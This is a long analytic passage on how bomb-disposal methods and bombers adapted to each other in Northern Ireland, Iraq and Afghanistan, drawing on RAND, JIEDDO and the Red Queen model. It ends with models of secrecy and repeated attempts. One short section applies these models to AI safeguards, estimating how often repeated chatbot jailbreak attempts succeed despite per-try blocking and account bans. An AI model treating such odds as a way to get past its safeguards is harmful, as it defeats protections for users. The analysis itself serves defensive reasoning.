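A veteran who commented on that page writes that Stewardson's voice was recorded, and that Stewardson had spotted the trap just before the bomb went off. Operators at the time called this type of bomb a "Castlerobin", and the veteran believes the recording saved other lives. This is one man's recollection on an internet forum, but if he is right, the Army learned from a trap that had worked. The British had rarely managed that in the war, when they depended on duds.

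The Army later recovered a similar bomb intact. An X-ray showed that it would explode if someone lifted it, tilted it or opened the lid. These bombs contained fairly little explosive, and Victoria Cross Online describes their main purpose as killing the people who tried to disarm them. The German Type 50 had the same purpose.

Major George Styles, the senior ATO in Northern Ireland, obtained a replica with a light bulb in place of the detonator. According to the Independent's *Lt-Col George Styles*, he built it himself from cake and biscuit tins, but in other accounts he ordered someone to make it. He practised on it at his kitchen table, with his children watching, until the bulb came on. "I would have been dead", he said later. After a long night he thought he had found a method that would work.

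Styles could fail on the replica as often as he needed to, whereas John Hudson had tried out his wartime methods on live bombs. But the replica was a copy of one specimen, and the next bomb might be different.

On 20 October, the IRA left the next bomb in a telephone booth at the Europa Hotel in Belfast, a new 12-storey building where much of the world's press was staying. It held more than 10 pounds of explosive. Styles had it X-rayed, and the plates had to go to a hospital for developing. He then worked in stages, planning each one before he began. When he thought the bomb was safe enough to move, his team tied a line to it and pulled it slowly out onto the pavement. The job took seven hours.

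Styles was sure he knew who had made the bomb and that the man would try again. Two days later, armed men put a bomb of almost 40 pounds on the hotel's reception desk. According to The Irish Times' *Bomb-disposal expert during the Troubles*, the X-ray showed the same underlying circuit, with many extra wires and switches added to confuse the team. The maker had also written "Tee-Hee, Hee-Hee, Ho-Ho, Ha-Ha". This bomb took nine hours to deal with, and Styles received the George Cross for the two jobs. The Masonic Great War Project dates the bombs to 18 and 20 October in its heading, but the official citation it reproduces starts on 20 October.

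If the bomb-maker was responding to his failure on 20 October, he did it in two days. With so many reporters in the building, he would have learned almost at once that his bomb had not gone off, but he would have had more trouble learning why, because Styles refused to describe his method. His changes are about what one would expect from someone who knew that the bomb had failed but perhaps not why. He kept the circuit and made it harder to read, which added two hours to the team's work but did not stop them. He could also have built both bombs before either was planted, in which case the decoy wiring is not evidence of how fast he learned.

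The Army's side of the exchange is easier to time. Styles had a working answer about six weeks after Stewardson's death.

Accounts of what followed are less reliable. Victoria Cross Online credits the teams under Styles with dismantling more than 1,000 devices in the year after the Europa bombs and destroying as many again. Melaugh, Lynn and McKenna, in *Background Information on Northern Ireland Society*, give official figures of only 471 bombs neutralised in all of 1972. The Independent gives more than 1,000 for Styles's posting from 1969 to 1972, and the official total for those four years is 982. The figure for the whole posting was probably misreported as a figure for one year.

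### The Wheelbarrow

Styles's method still required someone to spend hours beside the bomb, and it was designed for a box small enough to pull on a line. The IRA was about to start using much larger bombs, partly because of a successful security measure.

In May 1971 the security forces searched every quarry in Northern Ireland. Police controls on quarrying explosives then cut off the bombers' commercial supply, according to *Operation Banner*, the Army's 2006 analysis of the campaign. The IRA turned to homemade explosive, which was weaker, so each bomb needed more of it, and the bombers began to deliver it by car.

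The Army responded with the Wheelbarrow, a small tracked or wheeled vehicle that came into use in 1972 and that an operator controlled from a distance. According to Intersec (2018), the vehicle was originally meant just to drag a car bomb to a safer place before it exploded. The Army soon fitted it with disruptors, tools that break up a bomb before it can fire, so operators could render a bomb safe where it stood without walking up to it.

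The early versions of the Wheelbarrow were fairly crude. A former disposal operator writes in Standing Well Back's *Goliath* that they delivered explosive charges as often as disabling tools. He also doubts that a few British engineers came up with the design entirely on their own. A version from early 1973 had tracks shaped like those of the Goliath, a German demolition vehicle from the Second World War, and a newspaper at the time called it by that name. He cannot tell whether this was copying, a joke or a coincidence.

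Other equipment failed, including a wheeled shield that he believes had been used in Hong Kong in the 1960s. It dropped out of use in Northern Ireland after a short trial in the early 1970s, perhaps because the officer still had to walk up to the bomb and a bigger bomb could defeat the shield.

The Wheelbarrow has lasted much longer. The British Army's *Engineering Equipment* page describes the Mk8b version as the main remote-controlled vehicle for its bomb disposal teams. *Making safe* (Lisle, 2019) gives a more critical history of the machine. A Wheelbarrow stands at the centre of the Ulster Museum's gallery on the Troubles.

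A bomber who knows everything about a Wheelbarrow robot can probably destroy it, but destroying it doesn't kill the operator. Eric Moxey's wartime fuze extractor gave less protection because someone had to attach it by hand. Lieutenant Colonel Andy Stevens of the UK Defence Academy summed up the principle as "always put a robot into harm's way" (Shephard Media, 2011).

However, a robot cannot go everywhere, and it can break down or fail to finish the job. Its operator also needs a place to control it from, and he has to get there and back.

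### Rules, lures and attacks on routine

A lure is a bomb, a hoax or a false report that brings a team to a place where the bomber has planted another bomb. A secondary bomb is one that the bomber leaves where soldiers or police are likely to gather while they deal with the first. To use either, the bomber needs to know which road the team will take or where it will park, which he can learn by watching from a window. He doesn't need to know how the team disarms bombs. Teams answered some 56,000 calls over the campaign, which gave bombers many chances to watch them.

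An officer of the Irish Defence Forces, who faced some of the same bombs across the border, describes this development in An Cosantóir, the force's magazine. The devices were quite simple at first, but later ones targeted the disposal operators and became part of "more involved operations".

On 2 August 1979 a landmine killed Signalman Paul Reece of 321 EOD while his team was driving back from a job, according to *Last Post*, a Royal Signals memorial page. Felix Fund lists Gunner Richard Furminger's death on the same day. Neither the Wheelbarrow robot nor skill at disarming circuits would have helped them. But whoever fired the mine may have been willing to hit any Army vehicle, not specifically a disposal team's.

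The Army defended against this sort of attack mostly with habits and rules, such as the waiting period. If a bomb might have a timer, the team stayed away until the timer should have run out. The War Office had given similar advice in 1939. Waiting works just as well when the bomber knows about it, but it keeps the street closed for longer, which some bombers wanted.

Other precautions were harder to rely on than distance or waiting, because they depended partly on the bomber not being able to guess what the team would do. Even a sensible rule makes officers easier to predict when they all follow it. A team that always parks in the same safe-looking place, for example, creates a target, so it has to vary its habits and check its own position before it looks at the bomb.

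For many years the Army forbade open movement by road in South Armagh and flew people in by helicopter instead. The Ministry of Defence treats this as a mixed success, because supply flights used up flying hours that commanders wanted for operations.

The Ministry of Defence also describes how the Army tried to anticipate the bombers' next move. Staff played through a bomb attack as a table-top war game, from the bomber's first reconnaissance to the forensic clearance afterwards. They looked for a weakness, proposed a counter, and replayed the game with the counter in place. The Army decided against a general policy of setting off suspected bombs in advance, which would have worked at first, because the bombers had obvious ways to respond. That decision is a good example of what the Cranfield thesis means by outthinking the bombers.

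The thesis treats operator selection as another part of the change. That makes sense if the job had come to depend less on nerve. Officers still needed courage, but one who could bear to wait for hours while shopkeepers and police asked when they could have the street back was probably more useful than one who was eager to get to the bomb.

The IRA also had an organisation for learning. According to RUSI's *Terrorism and the IED*, its "engineering department" invented and adapted weapons and was mostly based in the Republic, out of reach of British forces. In the contest over radio-controlled bombs and jamming, the IRA analysed a piece of lost British equipment and developed a countermeasure that killed at least one soldier.

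Standing Well Back, written by a former operator, says that British disposal officers of his generation knew nothing about the bombs of earlier Irish republican campaigns. In the 1980s they met a thrown bomb that seemed new to them, but the IRA had made a similar one in about 1920.

### Deaths per 1,000 incidents

The table below combines the deaths listed by Felix Fund with the official bomb figures in Melaugh and colleagues. An "incident" is an explosion or a neutralised bomb. The Northern Ireland Secretary gave Parliament the same figures for the 1970s, except for a difference of one bomb in 1979 (Hansard, 1980).

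| Years | Deaths | Bombing incidents | Deaths per 1,000 incidents | Bombs neutralised | Deaths per 1,000 neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 2 | 1,515 | 1.3 | 493 | 4.1 |
| 1972 | 6 | 1,853 | 3.2 | 471 | 12.7 |
| 1973 | 4 | 1,520 | 2.6 | 542 | 7.4 |
| 1974 | 5 | 1,113 | 4.5 | 428 | 11.7 |
| 1975 | 3 | 635 | 4.7 | 236 | 12.7 |
| 1976 | 0 | 1,192 | 0 | 426 | 0 |
| 1977–80 | 4 | 2,132 | 1.9 | 609 | 6.6 |
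| 1981–93 | 2 | 4,521 | 0.4 | 1,587 | 1.3 |

Of the two measures of risk, the number of bombs neutralised covers the bombs that teams worked on but leaves out their visits to bombs that had already exploded. On 20 December 1971 alone, ATOs investigated 11 explosions, according to Hansard (1972). Neither measure includes false alarms, which teams also had to travel to.

From 1971 to 1975, one person died for about every 108 bombs neutralised. That is close to the wartime figure of roughly one death for every 125 unexploded bombs, though the two counts cover different kinds of work and the Northern Ireland count includes searchers.

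Disposal deaths fell from four a year in 1971–75 to about one every six and a half years in 1981–93, a 26-fold drop. The number of bombing incidents a year fell by a factor of just under four, and the risk of death per incident fell by a factor of nearly seven. Multiplied together, these account for the whole drop. The work became safer, and this contributed more to the fall in deaths than the decline in bombing did.

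These numbers are so small that a single bad day could change them. But if seven people had died in 1981–93 instead of two, the rate would still have been only half that of the early 1970s. The disagreement over whom to count doesn't explain the difference either. If all eight of the names missing from the thesis total belonged to 1971–75, the risk in those years would still have been about four times the later risk.

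### Which explanation fits

The year 1976 is the best evidence that fewer bombs cannot be the whole explanation for the fall in deaths. Almost as many bombs were neutralised that year as in 1974, when five people died, but nobody was killed. There had been 17 fatal incidents in the previous five years, so at the same rate there would have been three or four in 1976. The probability of having none by chance is about one in thirty. This is suggestive but not conclusive, particularly because the most striking year picked from a table will always look unlikely.

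The bombers may have changed their aims. The Ministry of Defence places most of the time bombs early in the campaign. It lists the main types as bombs that someone set off by radio or wire and booby traps set off by whoever disturbed them. A bomb meant for a passing patrol either explodes or is found, and it may never involve a disposal officer the way a time bomb in a hotel does. The IRA also reorganised into small cells in the mid-1970s, after heavy losses.

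That does not seem to have been the main reason, because one would expect it to have left disposal teams with less to do, and they neutralised about a third of all bombs in 1971–75 and slightly more than a third in 1981–93. Disposal deaths also fell much faster than deaths among soldiers generally. In Melaugh and colleagues' figures, regular Army deaths fell from 50 a year to about eight, a sixfold fall compared with the 26-fold fall for disposal and search teams. The IRA was still killing soldiers, but it had become much worse at killing members of these teams, or had stopped trying so hard to do so.

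It is difficult to choose between those two, because there is no yearly count of how many bombs had anti-handling devices. If the IRA built fewer Castlerobins after 1975, the risk per bomb would have fallen even if British methods had stayed the same. The bombers might have built fewer because the traps no longer killed anyone and could easily kill the person building them. In that case British methods would still deserve part of the credit.

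Intelligence probably did more to reduce the number of bombs than to make each one safer, since an arrest or a raid on a store stops a bomb before a disposal officer is involved. The exception is technical intelligence, which helped officers deal with the bombs themselves. Castlerobin had already shown its value, and the Army later became much faster at using it. According to the Ministry of Defence, after a chance find of IRA bomb parts in the 1980s, patrols changed their tactics within a week and had modified equipment within a month, and no bomb of that type worked against a patrol again. The Ministry calls the system behind this a "war winner". It was judging its own work, and the example concerns patrols, but the six weeks between Stewardson's death and the Europa Hotel bomb suggest that disposal officers could adapt nearly as quickly.

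That leaves equipment and doctrine. The Wheelbarrow robot arrived in 1972. The death rate per bomb neutralised fell somewhat in 1973, then rose again, and in 1975 it was as high as it had been in 1972. This counts against the robot having made the work much safer immediately, but it is compatible with a gradual effect. The Army was still changing the design in 1973, and a team needed a working Wheelbarrow and had to know how to use it before it could benefit.

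The timing fits the thesis reasonably well. The Army learned from a run of deaths between 1971 and 1975, wrote the lessons down, and then had a year without a death. The Ministry of Defence also dates the arrival of "world class" disposal expertise to the mid-1970s. But better robots, X-ray equipment and protective suits spread during the same years, so we cannot tell from the death figures alone how much the rules helped.

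The effects of equipment and concepts are also hard to separate in principle. A Wheelbarrow doesn't protect an officer who is in a hurry and decides to walk, and a rule to stay away from the bomb is not much use without some way to deal with it from a distance. Some rules, such as "Always put a robot into harm's way", are themselves about equipment. Weighing the two properly would require knowing, for every death after 1972, whether a Wheelbarrow was available and, if so, why someone went forward without it. The claim that concepts mattered most is plausible, but the numbers alone don't prove it. The claim that they mattered at all is better supported, because distance cannot explain how a team avoids a bomb planted where it parks.

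### What fatal cases leave out

Case studies suit this subject because each death had its own causes, and a count would not distinguish a man who died opening a box from one who died on the drive home. But people who study a death tend to look for the mistake that led to it. Suppose most of the officers who died had gone forward too early. That would be strong evidence that going early was a mistake if the survivors had usually waited, but very weak evidence if nearly everyone went forward early in those years. Disposal or search deaths occurred on only 17 days in 1971–75, while more than 2,000 bombs were neutralised, and most of those successful jobs left little record beyond a log entry.

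The non-fatal cases in the thesis help with this, but the author picked them because they had influenced later practice, so they are not a sample of ordinary work. An officer who did something reckless and was unharmed is unlikely to appear among the fatal or the non-fatal cases.

New rules also tend to follow a bad spell, and a bad spell is likely to be followed by a better one whatever anybody does. Part of the improvement after any particular death may therefore be due to chance, so the long period from 1981 to 1993 is better evidence than the quiet year of 1976.

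Death counts also don't show any harm caused by safer procedures. A longer wait could mean a wrecked shop or a bomb that exploded before anyone reached it. The official figures show no obvious sign that this happened on a large scale, since the share of bombs neutralised stayed about as high, but they combine bombs that a team was waiting on with bombs that exploded without warning. They also leave out the wounded, including any injured disposal officers.

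Almost all the evidence in this section comes from the British side. Notes from the IRA's engineering department would show whether the bombers knew why their traps had stopped killing people, and whether they stopped trying to kill disposal officers or kept trying and failed. Without such notes, even the two-day gap between the Europa bombs can be interpreted in more than one way.

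## Studies across several conflicts

Former IRA members and informers inside the group have published accounts of how it dealt with British security equipment. These give some of the bombers' side, but they are no substitute for the engineering department's own notes. Brian Jackson and eight colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, drew on them for *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), which compares the IRA with armed groups in three other conflicts. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues used statistics to study how the time between deadly attacks changed in Iraq and Afghanistan, without examining the bombers' reasons.

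Both studies are much broader than the two case histories, so they can show whether adaptation was limited to Germany or the IRA. But they examine the disposal officer's work less closely. RAND looked at how groups behaved, and Johnson counted days on which soldiers died. Neither followed a single disposal method from its introduction until it stopped working.

### Four sets of armed groups

Besides the IRA, RAND studied Jemaah Islamiyah and its allies in Southeast Asia, the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE) in Sri Lanka, and Palestinian groups such as Hamas. For each case, researchers read the published literature and interviewed academics, police and intelligence officers who knew the group. They listed the technologies the government had used and how the group had responded to each. They used no classified material, so a defence that worked well and stayed secret probably doesn't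 appear in the study.

The team chose conflicts in which the government had tried many kinds of technology and the group had survived. This produced many examples of groups getting round defences, and RAND acknowledges that this selection favours sophisticated groups. The study also can't show how often defences succeed, because a group that the government's technology had destroyed would not have qualified.

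RAND sorted what the groups did into four kinds of response:

- **Change practice.** All four sets of groups used attackers who did not fit the profile that the security forces were looking for.
- **Change technology.** The LTTE used satellite telephones, knowing that the Sri Lankan government could not monitor them.
- **Avoid the defence.** After the authorities put cameras and checkpoints around London's financial district, the IRA attacked places outside the cordon.
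- **Attack the defence.** In 1992 the IRA seriously damaged Northern Ireland's forensic science laboratory with a bomb of several thousand pounds.

These categories are so broad that almost anything a group did would fit one of them, and RAND notes that a response may occasionally fit more than one. They are more useful for considering what an attacker must know. A group that moves its attacks elsewhere only needs to know where the defence is. The defence may still work while the harm happens somewhere else, much as someone misusing AI might switch to a model without safeguards. Even tackling a system directly did not always require inside knowledge, as the IRA found a way round the Army's computerised vehicle checks without access to their internal details.

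RAND's evidence on bomb disposal comes almost entirely from Northern Ireland, because the IRA was the main group of the four that deliberately tried to counter disposal teams. The IRA gave shorter warnings to leave the teams less time, and it set traps for them. It also tried to overload them. At one point Belfast had three disposal teams, and several bombs mixed with a large number of hoaxes could keep all of them busy. Even an excellent and completely secret render-safe procedure can fail if no team is free to carry it out.

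The IRA's aims are often hard to determine. RAND points out that soldiers were among the group's main targets anyway, so a trap for a disposal team may have been another way to kill soldiers.

### Radio-controlled bombs and jamming

The contest over radio-controlled bombs went through more rounds than most. The Army's early equipment sent signals meant to set off the IRA's bombs early, which was dangerous in a city. Later equipment jammed the bomber's signal instead. The IRA changed the frequencies it used, then the coding of the signals, and eventually some of the technology, so the Army had to keep changing its jammers.

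The IRA also went back to older methods, such as setting off a bomb through a long wire, which a radio jammer cannot affect. One writer whom RAND cites describes the group's turn to sniping as a response to the Army's success at jamming. The jammers achieved something even when the IRA found a way round them, because a bomber using a wire has to be at the other end of it.

A former IRA leader claimed that the group had also learned to home in on signals from the Army's equipment. If that is true, the defence had created a new danger for the soldiers using it.

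In the episode described earlier, the IRA learned from a piece of lost British equipment. RAND adds a case where the group had no such help. For a time its bombs stopped going off as planned, and it had no practical way to find out why. Its engineers spent a lot of time and effort trying one change after another until the bombs worked again. RAND doesn't say whether jamming had caused the failures. The case suggests that keeping a defence secret can delay a determined opponent without stopping him.

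RAND calls the time before a group finds an answer the "window of effectiveness". It did not try to quantify its findings, so it gives no typical length for this window, but it does give some reasons why the length varies. A group can skip much of the work if another group has already solved the problem. Simple habits spread easily through manuals and the internet, but technical skill is harder to pass on. Some IRA splinter groups went back to simpler methods because they could not make the more advanced ones work, even with former IRA members.

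A defence can also remain useful after an adversary learns to counter it, because the countermeasures may not fully restore the adversary's earlier position. The IRA had to search its buildings, cars and weapons repeatedly for listening devices, and one mistake could still expose an operation. Brendan Hughes, a senior member, said that British technology had almost brought the group to a standstill. This helps explain why disposal deaths fell steeply during the campaign even though RAND lists many successful IRA countermeasures.

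### RAND's advice to defenders

Much of the advice in RAND's study for the US Department of Homeland Security is about what to do before buying a new defence. RAND advises designers to have people test the defence as an adversary would, including systems such as databases that an adversary may never see directly. Designers should also ask what information an adversary would need to get round it. If the defence depends on a secret, they should consider whether an adversary could discover it by probing the system from outside, perhaps sacrificing a few junior members.

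In the rest of its advice, RAND assumes that the adversary will eventually succeed. A defence that can change is better than one that can't, because a fixed defence is a fixed target. But repeated rounds could exhaust even an adjustable defence, so RAND recommends keeping alternatives in reserve, perhaps only partly developed. It compares this to holding a varied portfolio of investments.

This is sensible, though RAND did not test it. The study doesn't compare adjustable defences with fixed ones, or governments that held alternatives in reserve with those that didn't. The case for adjustable defences is still fairly strong, because a jammer that could block only the old frequencies would have been useless once the IRA switched to new ones. Asking what the adversary needs to know seems less powerful, given how often the IRA managed without inside information.

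RAND also warns that a defence can make an opponent more dangerous. Israeli security measures gave Palestinian groups a reason to strengthen their ties with Hizballah, the Lebanese armed movement, which could supply expertise and technology. Those ties might matter long after those measures were obsolete.

### Intervals between fatal days

Factory workers and surgical teams usually get faster with practice, and researchers describe the improvement with a "progress curve". Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, applied the same curve to insurgents. A revised version appeared in *Science* that July.

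They used a public database of coalition deaths in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003, in both cases up to the summer of 2010. They worked province by province. A "fatal day" was one on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier in the province, and they measured the number of days from each fatal day to the next. Their formula is:

τ(n) = τ(1) × n^(−b)

Here τ(1) is the interval between the first two fatal days, τ(n) is the nth interval, and b is how quickly the intervals shrink. Suppose the first interval is 60 days and b is 0.5. Raising 9 to the power of −0.5 gives one third, so the ninth interval is 20 days. If b is 0, every interval is 60 days and neither side gains. The table shows other values of b, also with a first interval of 60 days.

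| b | 1st interval | 4th interval | 9th interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 15 days | 7 days |
| 0.5 | 60 days | 30 days | 20 days |
| 0 | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| −0.5 | 60 days | 120 days | 180 days |

Unexpectedly, b and τ(1) seemed to be related. Across the provinces of Afghanistan, the points lay close to the line b = 0.91 × log₁₀ τ(1) − 1.25, with an R² of 0.9, so the line accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in b. On this line, a province with a first interval of 24 days has a b of about 0 and doesn't get worse, while one with a first interval of 300 days has a b of about 1, so it starts quietly and then deteriorates quickly. The 60-day example would have a b of about 0.37 rather than 0.5, and its ninth interval would be about 27 days.

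Johnson and colleagues explain the curves as a race between a "Red Queen", the insurgents, and a "Blue King", the military. In their model, the insurgents' lead has an equal chance of growing or shrinking by one step on each fatal day. After n fatal days, its typical distance from the starting point is the square root of n steps. If fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, b is 0.5. If the military never adapted, the lead would grow at every step and b would be 1. If it matched every advance, b would stay near 0.

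The fitted values spread around 0.5, but they range from about 0 to above 1, so the model is compatible with very different outcomes. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that the mathematics is the same whether the insurgents got ahead through clever tactics or luck, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence that anyone had learned to beat a particular defence.

In Iraq the pattern reversed around the time of the surge, when the United States sent extra troops. Intervals then generally got longer, giving a negative b. This counts against the idea that more soldiers simply meant more targets and more fatal days. But Johnson and colleagues used the same data to locate each province's turning point and to fit the curves, and choosing where a curve ends makes it easier to fit.

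The published version reported that insurgents had not pulled ahead as quickly with IEDs as with other attacks. According to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, this suggested to the researchers that the military "counteradapts to IEDs better than to other threats". Rates in the Afghan provinces of Kabul and Zabul also stayed steady, which the researchers interpreted as the military containing the escalation. This would fit the enormous US effort to counter IEDs, though the Pentagon body in charge of that effort partly funded the research.

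### Criticisms of the curves

The most detailed criticism appeared in *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage. It compares the 440 fatal IED attacks in the Afghan data with the total of at least 21,000 IEDs that exploded or were found. The sample is about 2 per cent of that total, and the figure for Iraq is about 1.4 per cent. Johnson and colleagues left out non-fatal attacks because they happened almost every day and so produced no useful intervals. Still, this is a serious problem for anyone interested in disposal, because the data include no bombs that a team made safe.

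The Monkey Cage also objects that the model leaves out civilians, whose support both sides were competing for, and that the paper barely tested other explanations. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who had studied similar data, offered one to Scientific American. He thought the size of the militant organisation determined the timing of attacks. A group that recruits more people can attack more often without any of them becoming more skilled.

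The straight line is also open to doubt. For each province, Johnson and colleagues plotted b against the starting value of the fitted curve, rather than the first observed interval. When a line is fitted to scattered points, an error that makes it steeper also tends to make it start higher. The two numbers can therefore rise together even if the provinces are unrelated. The published line implies that every province on it had an interval of about 24 days by around the twelfth or thirteenth interval. Provinces with roughly similar average paces and a lot of noise could produce a similar pattern.

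Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to be worth plotting, and leaving out the rest probably made the pattern look neater. A province that began with a 300-day interval and never got worse would have had only about ten fatal days over the whole period. Such a province would have been far from the line, but it might well have been left out. Neither problem proves that the relationship is false, but both make the R² of 0.9 weaker evidence for it.

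A blogger complained in *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my* that the work was curve-fitting rather than prediction, because it did not properly test the formula on held-back data. The criticism is a little harsh on the earlier version. To predict fatal days in Kandahar, for example, Johnson and colleagues fitted the line without Kandahar, then used only its first interval. The predictions were fairly close. But the line came from the complete histories of the other provinces, including years a forecaster would not yet have seen. They also didn't show that the formula did better than a simple rule, such as assuming that the latest interval would repeat.

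Brian Tivnan, a co-author, made a more modest claim in a University of Vermont article, saying that the method might not give the date of the eleventh fatal event but could show the general path from the second to the fiftieth. Johnson was less conciliatory, writing in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* (2011) that each of the recent critiques had fundamental flaws.

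### How many IEDs it took to cause a casualty

IEDs had caused more than 70 per cent of American combat casualties in Iraq by late 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). The Pentagon had set up the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) in 2006. It spent about 4 billion dollars a year and helped to fund Johnson's work. JIEDDO's *Annual Report FY 2008* (2008) states that each IED caused more than one coalition casualty on average in June 2003, but that by the end of 2008 it took more than nine IEDs to cause one.

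That comparison doesn't separate Iraq from Afghanistan, but the same report has figures for Iraq alone. IED incidents there in September 2008 were at 22 per cent of their level two years earlier and IED casualties were at 9 per cent, so there were about 2.4 times as many incidents per casualty. Casualties fell mostly because there were fewer bombs, whereas disposal deaths in Northern Ireland fell mainly because the risk per incident fell.

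The number of IEDs used per casualty can rise without casualties falling. In the U.S. Army's *Organization Makes Progress Defeating IEDs*, JIEDDO's earlier director, Montgomery Meigs, said that insurgents were using four to five times as many IEDs to cause one casualty as they had three and a half years before. But the number of Americans they killed and wounded had stayed about the same, because they were planting so many more. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008) criticises the measure for this reason, and adds that tips from Iraqis, better surveillance and better armour also affected it. JIEDDO credits the later decline partly to the surge, a ceasefire by a major Shia militia and many Sunnis turning against al-Qaeda.

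Jamming was also a large part of the American effort. By November 2008 JIEDDO had supplied more than 37,000 jammers and spent over $2.3 billion on jamming, and it had to change the equipment when insurgents changed frequencies. The committee also points out that soldiers might not know when a jammer had worked, because they could drive past a bomb without noticing it and leave it there for someone else. Neither side could easily tell which of its methods were working.

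In Afghanistan, the trend was the opposite. IED incidents rose by about a quarter in the 2008 financial year, while coalition casualties from IEDs nearly doubled, so the average incident caused more casualties. By August, IEDs made up about three quarters of all insurgent attacks. This counts slightly against the claim that the military was better at countering IEDs than other threats, though insurgents may have preferred IEDs because they were cheap and less risky to use.

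Since March 2007, the most common IEDs in Afghanistan had been ones that victims set off themselves, usually by driving over or stepping on them. Jamming doesn't stop these bombs. The insurgents may have chosen them for that reason, but they were also simpler to make, and JIEDDO describes Afghan IEDs as generally less sophisticated than Iraqi ones.

More detailed records could help settle this. The House committee reported that JIEDDO had recently begun tracking changes in bomb and trigger types and comparing them with the dates it introduced new countermeasures. With enough of those dates, researchers could work out how long each countermeasure stayed effective.

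## Theory: when a known procedure stops working

Three small models suggest some reasons why one countermeasure lasted for years and another for weeks. Their numbers are invented, and each model isolates one way an opponent's knowledge matters.

### A few traps slow every job

Suppose a disposal officer can choose between a quick method and a slow one. The quick method costs nothing unless the device has a trap, in which case the loss is L. The slow method is safe either way but always costs c, in hours of work and closed streets. If a share p of devices have the trap, the quick method loses pL per device on average, so the slow method is better when:

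p > c/L

With c = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 2 per cent. If 20 devices in 1,000 have traps, the total loss is 1,000 with either method. If 100 have traps, the loss rises to 5,000 with the quick method and stays at 1,000 with the slow one. The threshold falls as a life counts for more relative to a delay. With L = 1,000, the two methods break even at one trap in 1,000 devices.

In a large defensive minefield, perhaps one anti-tank mine in ten has a trap. That is five times the 2 per cent threshold, so clearance teams work slowly on every mine. The person who laid the mines is not hurt by the team knowing about the traps, because that knowledge slows the team down.

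Gutmann gives an example from the war at sea. Some German magnetic mines ignored up to 14 passing magnetic fields before they fired, so a single sweep no longer cleared a minefield. Working this out helped the British save ships, but they still had to sweep repeatedly.

The team can save time if it can find out which devices have traps. A perfect check that takes time t is better than using the slow method on every device if t is less than (1 − p)c. If one device in ten has a trap, the check is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 0.9c, which is nearly as long as the slow method takes. An imperfect check can also be good enough. If it misses one trap in ten, about 1.1 per cent of the devices it passes have traps, which is low enough to use the quick method on every device it passes. If it misses one in four, the figure is 2.7 per cent, and the team has to use the slow method on these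 devices too.

### Secrets that leak through use

Suppose a method works only while the bombers don't know about it, and each use reveals it with probability q. It lasts 1/q uses on average, or 100 uses if q = 0.01. At that rate, the chance that it is still secret is 37 per cent after 100 uses and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. A team that used the method every day would probably reveal it within months, but might keep it secret for years by saving it for a rare type of bomb.

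The Allies had broken German codes, but if they moved their air defences to meet a raid they had read about, the Germans might guess why and change the code. GCER, an economics research centre at Georgetown University, calls this the "use it and lose it" property of information.

Secrets can also leak without being used. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied when an attacker should use a secret way into a computer system. They define the secret's Stealth as the chance that it survives a use, which is 1 − q in the model above, and its Persistence as the chance that it survives a period without use. In their example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and a gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now. If Persistence is 0.8 and Stealth is 0.1, the attacker should wait until the stakes are at least 3. If both are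 0.8, the attacker should use the secret every year. If Persistence is 0.1, waiting makes little sense, because the opponent will probably discover the secret anyway.

The same reasoning applies to a defender with a secret method. Saving it for the most dangerous bombs makes sense only if the bombers are unlikely to work it out for themselves.

A defender who can replace the secret is in a better position. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* models a defender who hides real computers among decoys. The attacker's chance of telling them apart after a time t is 1 − e^(−κt), where κ is the attacker's learning rate. Rearranging the decoys resets this chance to zero. If κ is 0.1 a day, the chance reaches 50 per cent after a week, but a defender who rearranges everything weekly keeps the average at 28 per cent. The reset has to be complete,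 though. A disposal team that rotates among three methods will soon reuse one the bombers have already seen.

### A thousand tries

If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

If a safeguard stops 99.9 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent for 100 tries and more than 99 per cent for 5,000. Such a safeguard is therefore weak protection against someone who can keep trying with little effort or risk. An IRA bomber had to build and plant a new bomb for each attempt and risked arrest every time, whereas someone typing requests to a chatbot may risk nothing worse than a closed account.

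This calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. In practice, several tries may fail for the same reason. Suppose one of 1,000 types of attack always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks one type at random and repeats it 1,000 times still has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, while an attacker who tries each type once is certain to succeed. An attacker may also learn from failures, which raises the chance of success on later tries.

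The defender can also react. If the developer bans an account after ten failures, the chance of success per account is only about 1 per cent, but an attacker with 100 accounts again has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding. The true risk can therefore be far above or below the simple figure, and measuring it requires experiments like those in the next section.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy has its complete design. Only the key has to be secret, and users must be able to change it whenever they like. The American mathematician Claude Shannon summarized this as "the enemy knows the system".

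The leakage model shows why this is good advice. Thousands of people may use the same type of cipher machine, and sooner or later the enemy will capture a machine. Replacing every machine is slow and expensive, whereas changing a key takes minutes. The security researcher Steven Bellovin says a former American official told him that the official's agency assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

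The principle doesn't mean that a published design is secure, or that designers should always publish. It also assumes that the system has a key with too many possible values for the enemy to try them all. Most render-safe procedures have no such key. A bomber who knows that the team will use a magnet knows everything he needs. The closest equivalent in Northern Ireland was a team's choice of where to park. The IRA could know that teams varied their parking places without knowing which one a team would use that day, but there were only a few suitable places, so guessing was easy.

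### Committing first and choosing at random

Suppose a bomb disposal team can park in either of two places, and the bomber has one bomb to plant beforehand. If the team always parks in the same place, he can hit it every time. If it chooses by tossing a coin, he hits it half the time, even if he knows about the coin.

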